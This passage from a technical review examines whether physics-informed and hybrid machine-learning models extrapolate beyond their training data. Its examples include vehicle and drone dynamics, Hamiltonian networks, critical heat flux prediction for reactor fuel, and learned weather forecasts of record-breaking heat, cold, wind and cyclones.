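A ReLU network that learned the grippy curve up to 2 degrees and continued in a straight line would predict a force of 1.71 at 8 degrees. The formula rules this out because the force cannot exceed D, which is 1 here. But at small angles the force is close to B × C × D × α, so data from gentle driving determine only the product of the three coefficients, just as early case counts in an epidemic determine only the growth rate. The two roads cannot be distinguished from these data, and the predicted grip at 8 degrees would depend on the limits the designer chose. Racing data are better because racing drivers corner hard.

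Learned models have been tested on real machines outside their training range. In Neural-Fly (2022), O'Connell, Shi and colleagues trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flight in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, then flew the drone in a wind tunnel at up to 12.1. The drone followed its path much more closely than it did with standard controllers. The network supplies a set of possible air-force patterns, and the controller keeps adjusting their weights during flight based on the forces it measures. The drone's success in stronger wind therefore depends partly on new data from that wind. NOVA also adapts to new cases, but with an equation instead of measurements.

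In 2023, Djeumou and colleagues reported that a model with a physically constrained tyre formula, trained on less than three minutes of driving, controlled a Toyota Supra as it drifted at up to 45 mph. They also reported training a model of a six-rotor drone on three minutes of flight. The drone then flew manoeuvres in which its speeds and tilt angles reached nearly twice the highest values in the training data. The drone model also estimated its own uncertainty and was designed to give higher estimates away from the training data.

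Good control is limited evidence that a model predicts well. A controller measures the result of each command and corrects it many times a second, so a machine can follow its path well even if its model is 20 percent wrong. The same model might be useless for a forecast ten seconds ahead. For safety-critical systems, the results suggest that combining physical knowledge with constant measurement can extend the range of conditions a controller can handle, provided that new conditions develop slowly enough for it to adapt.

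More recent work on racing cars combines physics and learning in similar ways. *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars* (2025) uses networks with a built-in model structure to control steering. *DynSSM* (2026) adds physical knowledge to a network that keeps a memory of the car's past states. *Interactive Semi-Parametric On-Track Learning for Vehicle Dynamics in Autonomous Racing* (2026) trains the model on the track, so some unfamiliar conditions become training data.

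### Which part of the physics helps?

Hamiltonian networks, which derive motion from a learned energy function, predict the motion of pendulums much better than ordinary networks that learn how fast each quantity changes. The usual explanation was that Hamiltonian networks conserve energy. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that explanation was correct.

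The researchers trained both kinds of network on simulated pendulums and chains of springs, then ran predictions 20 times longer than the training sequences. A Hamiltonian network's learned energy function can differ from the true energy because only its slope matters in training, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in height. For any model whose predicted rate of change is wrong by less than δ, the researchers proved that the error in the true energy after time T is less than

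T × δ × G

where G is the steepest slope of the true energy in the region concerned. The bound is the same with or without a Hamiltonian structure. In the experiments, a Hamiltonian network was no better at conserving the true energy than an ordinary network with equally accurate predictions.

The researchers then added features to ordinary networks one at a time. A penalty that pushed a network towards a Hamiltonian structure gave no consistent benefit. They closed most of the gap with a much simpler change, which was to fix the rule that position changes at the rate given by velocity and let the network learn only the acceleration. On systems of springs, that was enough to match the Hamiltonian networks. On chains of pendulums, the Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage, apparently because the energy of a chain is a simpler function of its angles than the acceleration is.

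The ranking reversed on simulated robots, whose energy is not conserved because their motors add energy and their feet hit the ground. Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones on every robot, and the networks that learned only acceleration did best. Gruver and colleagues explain that assuming Hamiltonian motion made it hard to fit even the training data. The rule that velocity is the rate of change of position holds for both robots and pendulums, which may be why it helped in both.

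For a car or a reactor, a modest physical rule that always holds can be a more useful prior than an impressive law that holds only in ideal conditions. Comparing a complete physics-based model with a plain network also doesn't show which part of the physics-based model is useful.

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues ran one of the few other studies that separate the parts as carefully. On the Allen–Cahn equation, a better choice of units in the last layer cut the error from 20 to 16 percent, the extra check points alone cut it to 17, and the two together cut it to 12. So the units, which contain no knowledge of the equation, helped at least as much as the additional physics. Yadav and colleagues changed three things at once in each of their networks. Their adapted recurrent network's error at 90 seconds fell by three-quarters, although the network never used the heat equation. Replacing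 time with its square root probably produced some of that gain, but the tests don't isolate it from the other two changes.

### Were the comparisons fair?

A weak baseline can make a learned model look better than it is. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79 percent) had compared their model with a weak baseline. The review also found that researchers widely underreport negative results.

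Their review is about solving equations faster, so the 79 percent does not measure how often claims of extrapolation are wrong, but the habits it describes can still affect those claims. Teodorescu and colleagues, for example, report that a physics-informed network calculates lithium concentrations about 15 times faster (36 milliseconds against 551) than a finite-difference solver, which divides space and time into small steps. The solver would be faster but less accurate with larger steps, so the comparison is fair only if both methods reach the same accuracy.

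In tests outside the training data, a fair baseline should have the same information as the physics-based model. The data-only networks in NOVA's tests had no access to the equation, the new edge conditions or any data from the new cases. The comparison is therefore a good measure of how much the equation helps, but it doesn't show that NOVA is the best way to use it. A conventional solver with the same equation could also handle the new cases, and Wei and colleagues used one to produce the correct answers for the chemicals and the fluid. Any advantage of NOVA over such a solver would have to be speed.

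The same question arises for the electricity grid, because the study compared the PINN with statistical models, and the PINN's equations came from a simulator that already gave the right answers. A PINN might still be worthwhile there, because training a controller by trial and error takes huge numbers of simulated steps. The relevant comparison would then be how long it takes to train a good controller with the PINN and with the simulator, which the study leaves to future work.

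Tests on real machines need different baselines. They should show whether a hybrid beats the physics formula alone with carefully adjusted coefficients, and whether a simple rule, such as copying the last measurement, does nearly as well as the hybrid. The heated rod example shows how much such a rule can change the conclusion.

### When physics helped and when it did not

Physics helped most when the physical law held in the new case and the model applied it there. NOVA met both conditions by refitting to each new equation, and the grid's PINN met them because its check points covered the whole range. The PINNs that failed on the Burgers equation used a correct law but applied it only up to time 0.5. The Hamiltonian networks applied their law everywhere, but it was false for the robots.

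A designer can control where a model applies a physical law by adding check points, changing the model's structure or refitting. It is harder to know whether the law holds in the new conditions, and this can't be determined from the training data. In a simulation, researchers decide whether the law holds by choosing the equation, so the large gains in simulated tests are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for real equipment.

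The distance between the training data and the new conditions also matters. Models extrapolated without much help when the solution changed smoothly or the test lay just outside the training range, and in those cases a simple rule sometimes did as well as a physics-based network. Sharp changes are more dangerous and harder to predict. One example is the point at which boiling water stops cooling reactor fuel, where engineers have only approximate formulas to build on.

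## Do hybrid models better predict when reactor fuel will lose its cooling?

Physicists have no exact law for critical heat flux (CHF), the heat flow at which boiling water stops cooling a fuel rod effectively, so engineers rely on formulas and a table fitted to experiments. Hybrid models, which add a learned correction to one of these, usually predict CHF better than the formula or table alone. They are much more accurate than networks that learn only from data when training examples are scarce, but little or no better when there are thousands. In tests on rod bundles, which resemble a reactor core more than the tubes in the training data do, the best hybrid did well but the worst was less accurate than the table alone.

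### Why critical heat flux limits a reactor's power

Boiling water cools a hot surface well as long as bubbles form on it and break away. In a pressurised-water reactor, where the coolant stays mostly liquid, too much heat makes the bubbles merge into a blanket of steam that keeps water off the fuel rod. In a boiling-water reactor, steam fills most of the upper part of the channel and only a thin film of water covers the rods, so too much heat dries out the film. In both cases, the rod's surface then heats up quickly, which can break the metal cladding and may even melt the fuel (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*).

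Reactor designers therefore set a minimum for the ratio of predicted CHF to the actual heat flow. Ahmed, Gatti and Zio (2025), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Vertical Tubes by Physics-informed Neural Networks*, give 1.3 as the minimum that the NRC requires. How large the ratio must be depends on how accurate the prediction is. The NRC's reviewers look for at least a 95 percent chance that the hottest rod keeps its cooling. If measured values scatter around the predictions in a bell curve with a relative standard deviation s, the ratio must be at least

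1/(1 − 1.645s)

A scatter of 14 percent requires a ratio of 1.30, and a scatter of 5 percent requires only 1.09. On this criterion alone, the smaller scatter would let the hottest rod produce about 19 percent more heat. A prediction that is too high is more serious than one that is too low, because it can destroy the fuel rather than just reduce the plant's output.

### Formulas that are themselves fits

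To measure CHF, experimenters pump water up a heated tube and raise the power until the wall temperature jumps. The NRC has published 24,579 such measurements from 59 sources, spanning 60 years.

Most formulas use the tube's diameter, the pressure, the mass of water flowing through each square metre per second, and the quality, which is roughly the share of the flow that has turned to steam. Two common formulas are the Biasi correlation, based on about 4,500 measurements, and the Bowring correlation, based on about 3,800. The 2006 Groeneveld look-up table lists the CHF in an 8-millimetre tube for combinations of pressure, flow and quality. Users interpolate between the entries and multiply by factors for other diameters and for uneven heating. Its developers used the measurements that the NRC later published, plus some proprietary ones.

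The physics in these tools is much weaker than in the heat equation. Each is a fit to data with a limited range, and it can fail even inside that range. Furlong and colleagues tested the Biasi and Bowring formulas on measurements of dried-out films, within the range where both are meant to hold. The mean error was about 7 percent for each, but the largest error was 171.8 percent for Biasi and 626.4 percent for Bowring.

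The same formula can also look accurate or poor depending on how an engineer applies it, because the quality depends on the heat flow the formula predicts. In the direct method, the engineer puts the known quality into the formula. In the heat-balance method, the engineer finds the heat flow that the formula predicts from the quality that same heat flow would produce.

Suppose the true law is CHF = 3,000 − 4,000x, where x is the quality, and a heat flow q produces a quality of q/2,000 at the end of the tube. The true CHF is then 1,000, at a quality of 0.5. A formula that is 20 percent too high everywhere gives 1,200 by the direct method but only 1,059 by the heat-balance method. The heat-balance result is lower because the extra heat makes more steam, which reduces the CHF that the formula predicts.

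The Bowring formula's mean error on the NRC's tube data is about 9 percent by heat balance and about 100 percent by direct substitution, so errors from studies that use different methods are not comparable. The simple heat balance works only in an isolated tube, because water in a rod bundle mixes between neighbouring channels.

### Training on slow flow, testing on fast flow

Zhao, Shirvan and colleagues (2019), in *On the prediction of critical heat flux*, built hybrids on the look-up table and on a physics-based model, the Liu model. The Liu model assumes that cooling fails when heat evaporates the thin layer of water trapped under a passing blanket of steam. If the layer has thickness δ and density ρ, the water needs h joules per kilogram to evaporate, and a blanket of length L moves at speed U, then

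CHF = ρ × δ × h × U/L

The physics is clear, but the thickness, length and speed all need further approximations. On its own, the Liu model was much less accurate than the table.

When the researchers shuffled the data and held some out for testing, the choice between the two starting points hardly mattered. The learned corrections made up for the Liu model's larger errors, so the hybrids were about equally accurate. The choice mattered a great deal when the researchers trained only on slow flows and tested on faster ones. The table gives relative root-mean-square errors, in percent, for a random forest alone, each starting point alone, and hybrids that correct each starting point with a random forest. Flow is in kilograms per square metre per second.

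| Fastest flow in training | Training tests | Forest alone | Table | Table hybrid | Liu model | Liu hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,242 | 21 | 12 | 10 | 27 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 794 | 25 | 10 | 7 | 36 | 12 |
| 1,500 | 297 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 33 | 17 |
| 800 | 74 | 38 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 28 |

With only 74 training tests, the table hybrid was no better than the table alone. It still did far better than the forest alone because the table already covered fast flows. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, only the learned correction extrapolated in this experiment. Using a forest for the correction probably also helped, because a forest's output stays constant beyond its training data. A correction that continued in a straight line could have done more harm.

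The researchers also trained the Liu hybrid on narrow ranges of pressure and tested it at other pressures. Measurements from 4 to 14 megapascals, or from 16 to 19, were enough to predict CHF at 15 megapascals with an error under 10 percent. No range of other pressures was enough to do this at 8 megapascals. Zhao and colleagues suggest using maps of these results to decide where new experiments are worth their cost.

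### Nine training examples

In a 2024 experiment that Furlong and colleagues describe, a plain network trained on only nine measurements had an error of 48.25 percent, while hybrids built on the Biasi and Bowring formulas stayed below 6.40 percent. In their own study, they repeated the comparison with an ensemble of 20 networks; a Bayesian network, which learns a range of values for each parameter; and a deep Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on how similar a new case is to the training cases. The table gives mean errors in percent after training on nine measurements.

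| Method | No formula | Biasi hybrid | Bowring hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 35.4 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Bayesian network | 89.6 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 62.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Formula without correction | – | 6.9 | 6.8 |

Nearly all of the hybrids' accuracy came from their formulas. The best hybrid improved on its formula by less than one percentage point, and three of the six were worse than the formula they were meant to correct. The hybrids also had an advantage over the plain networks, because both had nine measurements but the hybrids also had a formula that summarizes thousands. The test cases came from the same ranges as the training cases, so the experiment measures how well the models cope with scarce data and provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

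The hybrid ensembles were also overconfident. The predictions of the 20 networks in the Biasi hybrid ensemble differed by only 1.9 percent on average, although their mean error was 6.1 percent. All 20 corrected the same formula, so they shared most of its errors. The plain ensemble was far less accurate, but its members' predictions differed by 23.5 percent, which a user could at least have taken as a warning. The Bayesian hybrids, by contrast, overestimated their uncertainty.

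With 7,350 training measurements, the gap almost disappeared. The mean error was 1.95 percent for the plain ensemble, 1.85 percent for the Biasi hybrid and 1.88 percent for the Bowring hybrid. The plain ensemble's largest single error was slightly smaller than either hybrid's.

### Inside a reactor simulation program

Engineers run CHF models inside programs that simulate the water and steam in a reactor core, such as CTF. In *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a plain network and two hybrids to CTF. They tested the models on 2,458 held-out tube measurements and on 224 cases from the Bennett experiments, a British series from the 1960s that was not in the training data. Errors are in percent.

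| Model | Mean error, held-out tubes | Largest error, held-out tubes | Mean error, Bennett tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi formula | 20.6 | 4,630 | 9.5 |
| Bowring formula | 9.0 | 109 | 9.4 |
| Plain network | 3.3 | 68 | 7.8 |
| Biasi hybrid | 5.5 | 4,446 | 3.6 |
| Bowring hybrid | 2.9 | 607 | 6.1 |

The means leave out each model's 12 largest errors on the held-out tubes, as well as cases in the Bennett tests where a formula predicted zero. The Biasi formula sometimes gave a negative heat flow, which CTF replaces with zero.

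The plain network was about as accurate as the hybrids on average and had by far the smallest worst error. An error above 100 percent must be an overprediction, which is the dangerous direction. Furlong and colleagues trace the Biasi formula's extreme errors to cases outside its valid range, and the hybrid's worst errors seem to occur there too. A learned correction that works well for thousands of ordinary cases may not cancel the formula's few huge errors. Designers could avoid some of them by using another model outside the formula's range.

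The Biasi hybrid was the worst learned model on the held-out tubes but the best on the Bennett tests. The Bennett tests all used the same pressure and tube width and lay well inside the training data, so the result shows more about how rankings vary between datasets than about extrapolation.

Ahmed and colleagues used a penalty instead of a correction. They trained a network to match the measurements and also to agree with W-3, a formula that the reactor maker Westinghouse developed. The mean error was 10.13 percent without a penalty, 10.09 percent with a penalty for departing from the formula's values, and 10.29 percent with a penalty for departing from its slopes. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0 to 1, and the best were 0.04 and 0.001, so the most accurate networks made almost no use of the formula.

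### A blind test of 48 models

Models look more accurate when tested on held-out data from the same source as their training data than they would on unfamiliar data, so the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised an international test. Participants trained their models on the NRC database and then predicted 560 measurements that only the organisers had seen. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presented preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions, and a full report was still in preparation.

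About 250 of the hidden measurements lay outside the range of the database. In 219 of them the tube was wider than 16 millimetres, the database's maximum, and in 34 the flow was above 8,000 kilograms per square metre per second. On hidden cases inside the range, the best models had errors two to three times smaller than the look-up table's. On the wide tubes, the best models' errors were up to two times smaller. The table does not cover flows above 8,000, so the models could not be compared with it there.

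Every kind of model was less accurate outside the range, and the networks lost the most accuracy on wide tubes. Models made of decision trees seemed to extrapolate better, although a tree did worst in the braking example. The results probably differ because CHF changes much less with tube width than braking distance does with speed. The table's standard adjustment lowers CHF by only about a fifth between 16 and 25 millimetres and then holds it constant, so if that adjustment is right, a tree's constant prediction would be at most about 25 percent too high. Constant predictions may simply have suited wide tubes, which would not make trees safer in general.

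The organisers also asked for predictions along "slices", in which one input changes and the others stay fixed. The models mostly agreed where there were measurements and differed widely where there were none, even at points inside the range of the database. Disagreement between models of different types can thus reveal gaps in the data that checking each input's minimum and maximum would miss.

Nearly all of the 48 models learned directly from the measurements, so the test does not compare hybrids with plain networks. Its results still suggest how much error a designer should expect when using a learned CHF model outside its training data.

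### Why heated length predicts without being a cause

Almost every model in the blind test used heated length, the length of tube that receives heat, as an input. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* that adding it cut a plain network's mean error on tubes from 13.8 to 8.8 percent. But Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) warn in the blind test's rules, *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, that there is no good physical reason for heated length to have such an effect in long tubes.

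Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In an evenly heated tube, the heat that enters through the wall equals the heat that the water gains, so

CHF = G × D × (h × x + s)/(4L)

where G is the flow, D the diameter, L the heated length, h the heat needed to turn a kilogram of water into steam, x the quality at the outlet, and s the heat needed to bring a kilogram of the incoming water to boiling. A model that received all of these would not have to learn anything about boiling, because it could calculate the answer. For this reason, the rules tell participants to leave out at least one of them. Most models left out only s.

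At a pressure of 7 megapascals, h is about 1,500 kilojoules per kilogram. With a flow of 2,000, an 8-millimetre tube, an outlet quality of 0.3 and s between 100 and 400, the CHF must lie between 2,200 and 3,400 kilowatts per square metre in a one-metre tube, and between 550 and 850 in a four-metre tube. Knowing the length therefore narrows the range of possible CHF values a great deal, but only because of how the experiments work.

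The equation assumes even heating, but reactor fuel heats unevenly along its length. In *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power*, Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) digitised 651 measurements with even heating and 888 with uneven heating from a Korean report. They trained a network on the even cases, with length as an input, and it was much less accurate on the uneven ones. The root-mean-square error also rose from 27 to 74 percent for the Bowring formula, from 62 to 74 percent for Biasi, and from 20 to 36 percent for the look-up table, even though the table was adjusted for uneven heating. Formulas that do not use length also became less accurate, so the network's results do not prove that including length caused its errors.

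### From tubes to rod bundles

A reactor core contains thousands of parallel rods, with water flowing between them and spacer grids holding them in place. Furlong and colleagues first tried their tube-trained models on eight tests of a 25-rod bundle, reported in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2026). They give the table hybrid's mean error as 1.30 percent, but in that average, predictions that were too high cancel others that were too low. The average size of its errors was 6.4 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the plain network and 21.3 percent for the table. However, the table hybrid's prediction was too high in six of the eight tests, whereas the plain network's was always too low.

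In September 2026, the team published a much larger test with 4,863 measurements on square bundles of 9 to 25 rods. The data came from a collection sponsored in 1982 by the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body. They took the measured power at which cooling failed, used CTF to calculate the local flow and pressure, and compared each model's predicted CHF with the measured CHF. They did not retrain any model.

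About 67 percent of the bundle cases lay within the range of the tube data on every input, but only 48.7 percent lay inside the convex hull of the tube data. That share fell to 35.6 percent when heated length was an input. The typical bundle case was about 29 times as far from the nearest tube measurement as tube measurements were from each other.

Diameter contributed more to this shift than any other input, accounting for just under half of the average squared distance. It also has a different meaning in a bundle. A tube's diameter is its width, but for the channel between rods, CTF uses the heated diameter, which is four times the flow area divided by the length of heated wall around it. If rods 9.5 millimetres wide have centres 12.6 millimetres apart, the heated diameter is 11.8 millimetres. Replacing one of the four rods around the channel with an unheated tube of the same width raises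 it to 15.7 millimetres, although the channel's shape stays the same. A third of the cases had diameters larger than the widest tube in the training data, and the relationship between diameter and CHF may have changed as well.

The table gives errors in percent. For the learned models, the tube errors are averages over 20 training runs, and the bundle errors come from one of those runs.

| Model | Mean error, tubes | Mean error, bundles | Median error, bundles |
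|---|---|---|---|
| W-3 formula | – | 31.7 | 24.5 |
| Bowring formula | 100.5 | 54.1 | 36.9 |
| Look-up table | 20.0 | 28.6 | 23.5 |
| Plain network | 13.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 |
| Bowring hybrid | 14.7 | 39.1 | 28.7 |
| Table hybrid | 12.7 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| Plain network with length | 8.8 | 21.8 | 18.3 |
| Bowring hybrid with length | 9.8 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Table hybrid with length | 8.3 | 27.3 | 21.8 |

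The table hybrid without length had the lowest median error, and the plain network with length had the lowest mean error. A designer who chose the most accurate model on tubes would have picked the table hybrid with length, which was hardly better on bundles than the look-up table alone.

The Bowring hybrid without length did worse than the plain network and the look-up table. The formula made large errors on tubes, so the learned correction had to be large too. On bundles the formula's errors were different in size, so a correction learned on tubes would no longer cancel them. The look-up table was the steadiest of the three older methods across pressures, flows and qualities, which left a smaller and more regular error to correct. Furlong and colleagues conclude that the value of a correction depends strongly on the formula and the inputs.

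Adding heated length as an input improved the plain network and the Bowring hybrid but made the table hybrid worse. The models with length were expected to be less accurate on the 1,467 tests with uneven heating, but they were generally about as accurate as on the evenly heated tests, or more so. The Bowring hybrid without length was also more accurate on the uneven tests, with a median error of 21.0 percent against 32.8 percent on the even ones. Nobody has yet explained this pattern.

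These errors come from the simulated flow as well as the CHF models. In one bundle, changing only the coefficient that sets how strongly water mixes between channels altered the ratio of CHF to actual heat flow by more than 45 percent. Furlong and colleagues avoided choosing a coefficient that would favour any one model, but a different mixing formula might have changed the ranking.

Even the table hybrid was wrong by more than 25 percent in 29 percent of the bundle tests, compared with 46 percent for the look-up table. Most models tended to underpredict CHF, which is the safe direction. The table hybrid had the smallest bias of this kind, so it would need its own safety margin for the cases where it overpredicted CHF.

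The bundle test also did not compare the hybrid with the strongest existing methods, the formulas that reactor designers mostly use. Designers rely on these formulas, which are developed from tests on their own fuel and are each valid over a limited range, because general-purpose tools are not accurate enough. The test therefore does not show that a tube-trained hybrid could replace such a formula.

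Retraining on some bundle measurements might help, and Furlong and colleagues propose it as a next step. In *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (2025), they tested one way of adapting a network from tubes to rectangular channels, which improved accuracy. They also warn that if the new conditions are too different, simply reusing a trained network can be less accurate than training one from scratch on the few new measurements.

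## Do physics-based forecasts beat learned ones on record-breaking weather?

Learned models now predict most record-breaking heat and cold better than physics-based ones. A study published in April 2026 found the opposite for older learned models. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score forecasts. Results for wind are mixed, and learned models still underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones.

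### Two ways to forecast the same day

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations of motion and heat to calculate how the air in each box changes. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as individual clouds. A learned model such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, then uses that prediction as the next input.

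Weather allows an unusually fair comparison of physics-based and learned models because both forecast the same days and the outcome is soon known. The physics-based models are also strong baselines, unlike those in many machine learning papers. Record-breaking days test extrapolation in particular, because the equations of motion still apply beyond the record but a learned model's training data contain no such value for that place.

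Most learned models still take their starting state from a physics-based system and train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

### Records that learned models underestimated

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined the record for each patch of land and calendar month as the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Neighbouring patches count separately, so a single heatwave can account for many of these cases.

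Over the whole year, all three learned models forecast wind better than HRES, and GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). On the records alone, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and those they did predict were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a "soft cap", while HRES's errors grew much less.

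The three learned models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so comparing their forecasts would have exposed only some of the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a statement from Zhang's institute, KIT (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Storms stronger than any in training

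Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation more directly by retraining NVIDIA's FourCastNet without the training samples in which air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms, whose central pressure in ERA5 falls below 970 hectopascals.

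The retrained model predicted ordinary weather, and even the storms' paths, about as well as the full version, which was trained on all the data. But the pressure in its storms barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the full version's 255 forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, and none of the retrained version's did. A third version, trained with the same amount of data removed at random, did as well as the full one, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

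When the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still had some success with Category 5 storms in that ocean because it had trained on strong cyclones elsewhere. Winter storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help, probably because a different process drives them.

A local weather record is not always new to a model trained on the whole globe. Before July 2022, London had never recorded 40 °C, but many other places reach it every summer. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) uses the term "translocation" for applying what a model learned in one region to another. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms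 elsewhere.

### Why an average forecast mutes extremes

Three papers from October 2026 dispute how much errors on record-breaking weather show about a model's ability to extrapolate. One objection concerns the predictions of the older models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. These models are deterministic, so they give one number for each place and time. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error or a similar measure, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes.

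Suppose that next Tuesday has a four-in-five chance of reaching 36 °C and a one-in-five chance of reaching 44 °C, in a town where the record is 40 °C. The best forecast by squared error is

0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 44 = 37.6 °C

This forecast never predicts a record and is 6.4 degrees too low whenever one occurs. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal average forecast underpredicts by more when researchers select more extreme outcomes. The apparent soft cap therefore doesn't prove that a model cannot extrapolate. HRES, by contrast, calculates one physically possible future, in which the temperature may reach 44 degrees.

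But averaging alone cannot explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. A model that picked one of the two futures at random with the right odds would be exactly right on a fifth of the record days and 8 degrees too low on the rest. Its mean squared error on record days would be 51, against 41 for the average forecast. So either HRES had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to predict extremes too often or a favourable choice of reference data, or the learned models fell short of an ideal average. The gap between HRES and the learned models was also widest at short lead times, when the future is least uncertain and averaging should matter least.

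### The forecaster's dilemma

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored forecasts only when the weather broke a record. By that measure, someone who forecast 44 °C for the town every week would have a perfect score, despite being 8 degrees wrong four weeks out of five. Scoring only the extreme outcomes rewards forecasters for exaggerating, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

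Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem, so they also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both models had predicted a record, and drew curves that count false alarms as well as misses. HRES did better on both checks. The dilemma is therefore a reason to distrust their main score, but it does not by itself overturn their result.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the score matters. One of its authors was also the lead author of the April study. The paper compares HRES with three learned models on the same weather in 2022, at lead times of one to ten days. Its rates imply the following for every 100 heat records that occurred (Aurora is a learned model from Microsoft).

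| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast the most heat records, but it predicted about one and a half times as many as occurred. For cold and wind records, it predicted close to the right number, while the learned models again predicted too few.

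HRES generally had the smallest errors when only actual records were counted. Biegert and colleagues then used a score that also counts false alarms, and HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. But this score favours cautious forecasts, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C followed by an outcome of 42 °C is penalised 4 points, while a forecast of 42 °C followed by an outcome of 38 °C is penalised 12.

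How heavily to weigh misses against false alarms depends on the user. In the table, choosing HRES over Aurora avoids about 26 misses per 100 records but adds 88 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for deadly heat.

Users of a learned model could also issue a warning whenever its forecast came within a degree or two of the record. Biegert and colleagues found that such adjustments could matter a great deal, because the models contained roughly similar information about extremes. Most of the difference in the scores came from how often and how strongly each model predicted extremes. When the researchers statistically adjusted every model's forecasts before scoring them, HRES no longer consistently beat the learned models.

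### Which data count as the truth

No complete measurement of the weather exists, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate, such as ERA5 or HRES-fc0, the state from which each HRES forecast starts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted, for 2022, 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

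In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed a common practice and scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. When every model was scored against ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES in two-day forecasts of ERA5's heat and cold records. When the same forecasts of the same records were scored against HRES-fc0, HRES had the smallest errors.

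For wind, by contrast, HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred, whichever reference the researchers used. This part of the April result holds up best against the criticism, although the comparison still counts only record events.

### Learned ensembles against the European ensemble

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem by giving many possible outcomes instead of one. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the estimated chance of a new record is about 20 percent. The European Centre produces its ensemble by running its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting states. Newer learned models also produce ensembles and train on scores that reward a realistic range of outcomes.

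Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the European ensemble over land in 2022. Their score covers both the chance of breaking a record and the size of the excess, and it counts every day, so exaggerated forecasts gain no advantage. Measured against ERA5, all four learned ensembles beat the European one on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. The table shows the percentage improvement in the score, from the weakest of the four to the strongest.

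| Threshold | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat record | 18 to 34 | 2 to 10 |
| Far beyond the heat record | 55 to 62 | 26 to 46 |
| Cold record | 34 to 41 | 9 to 17 |

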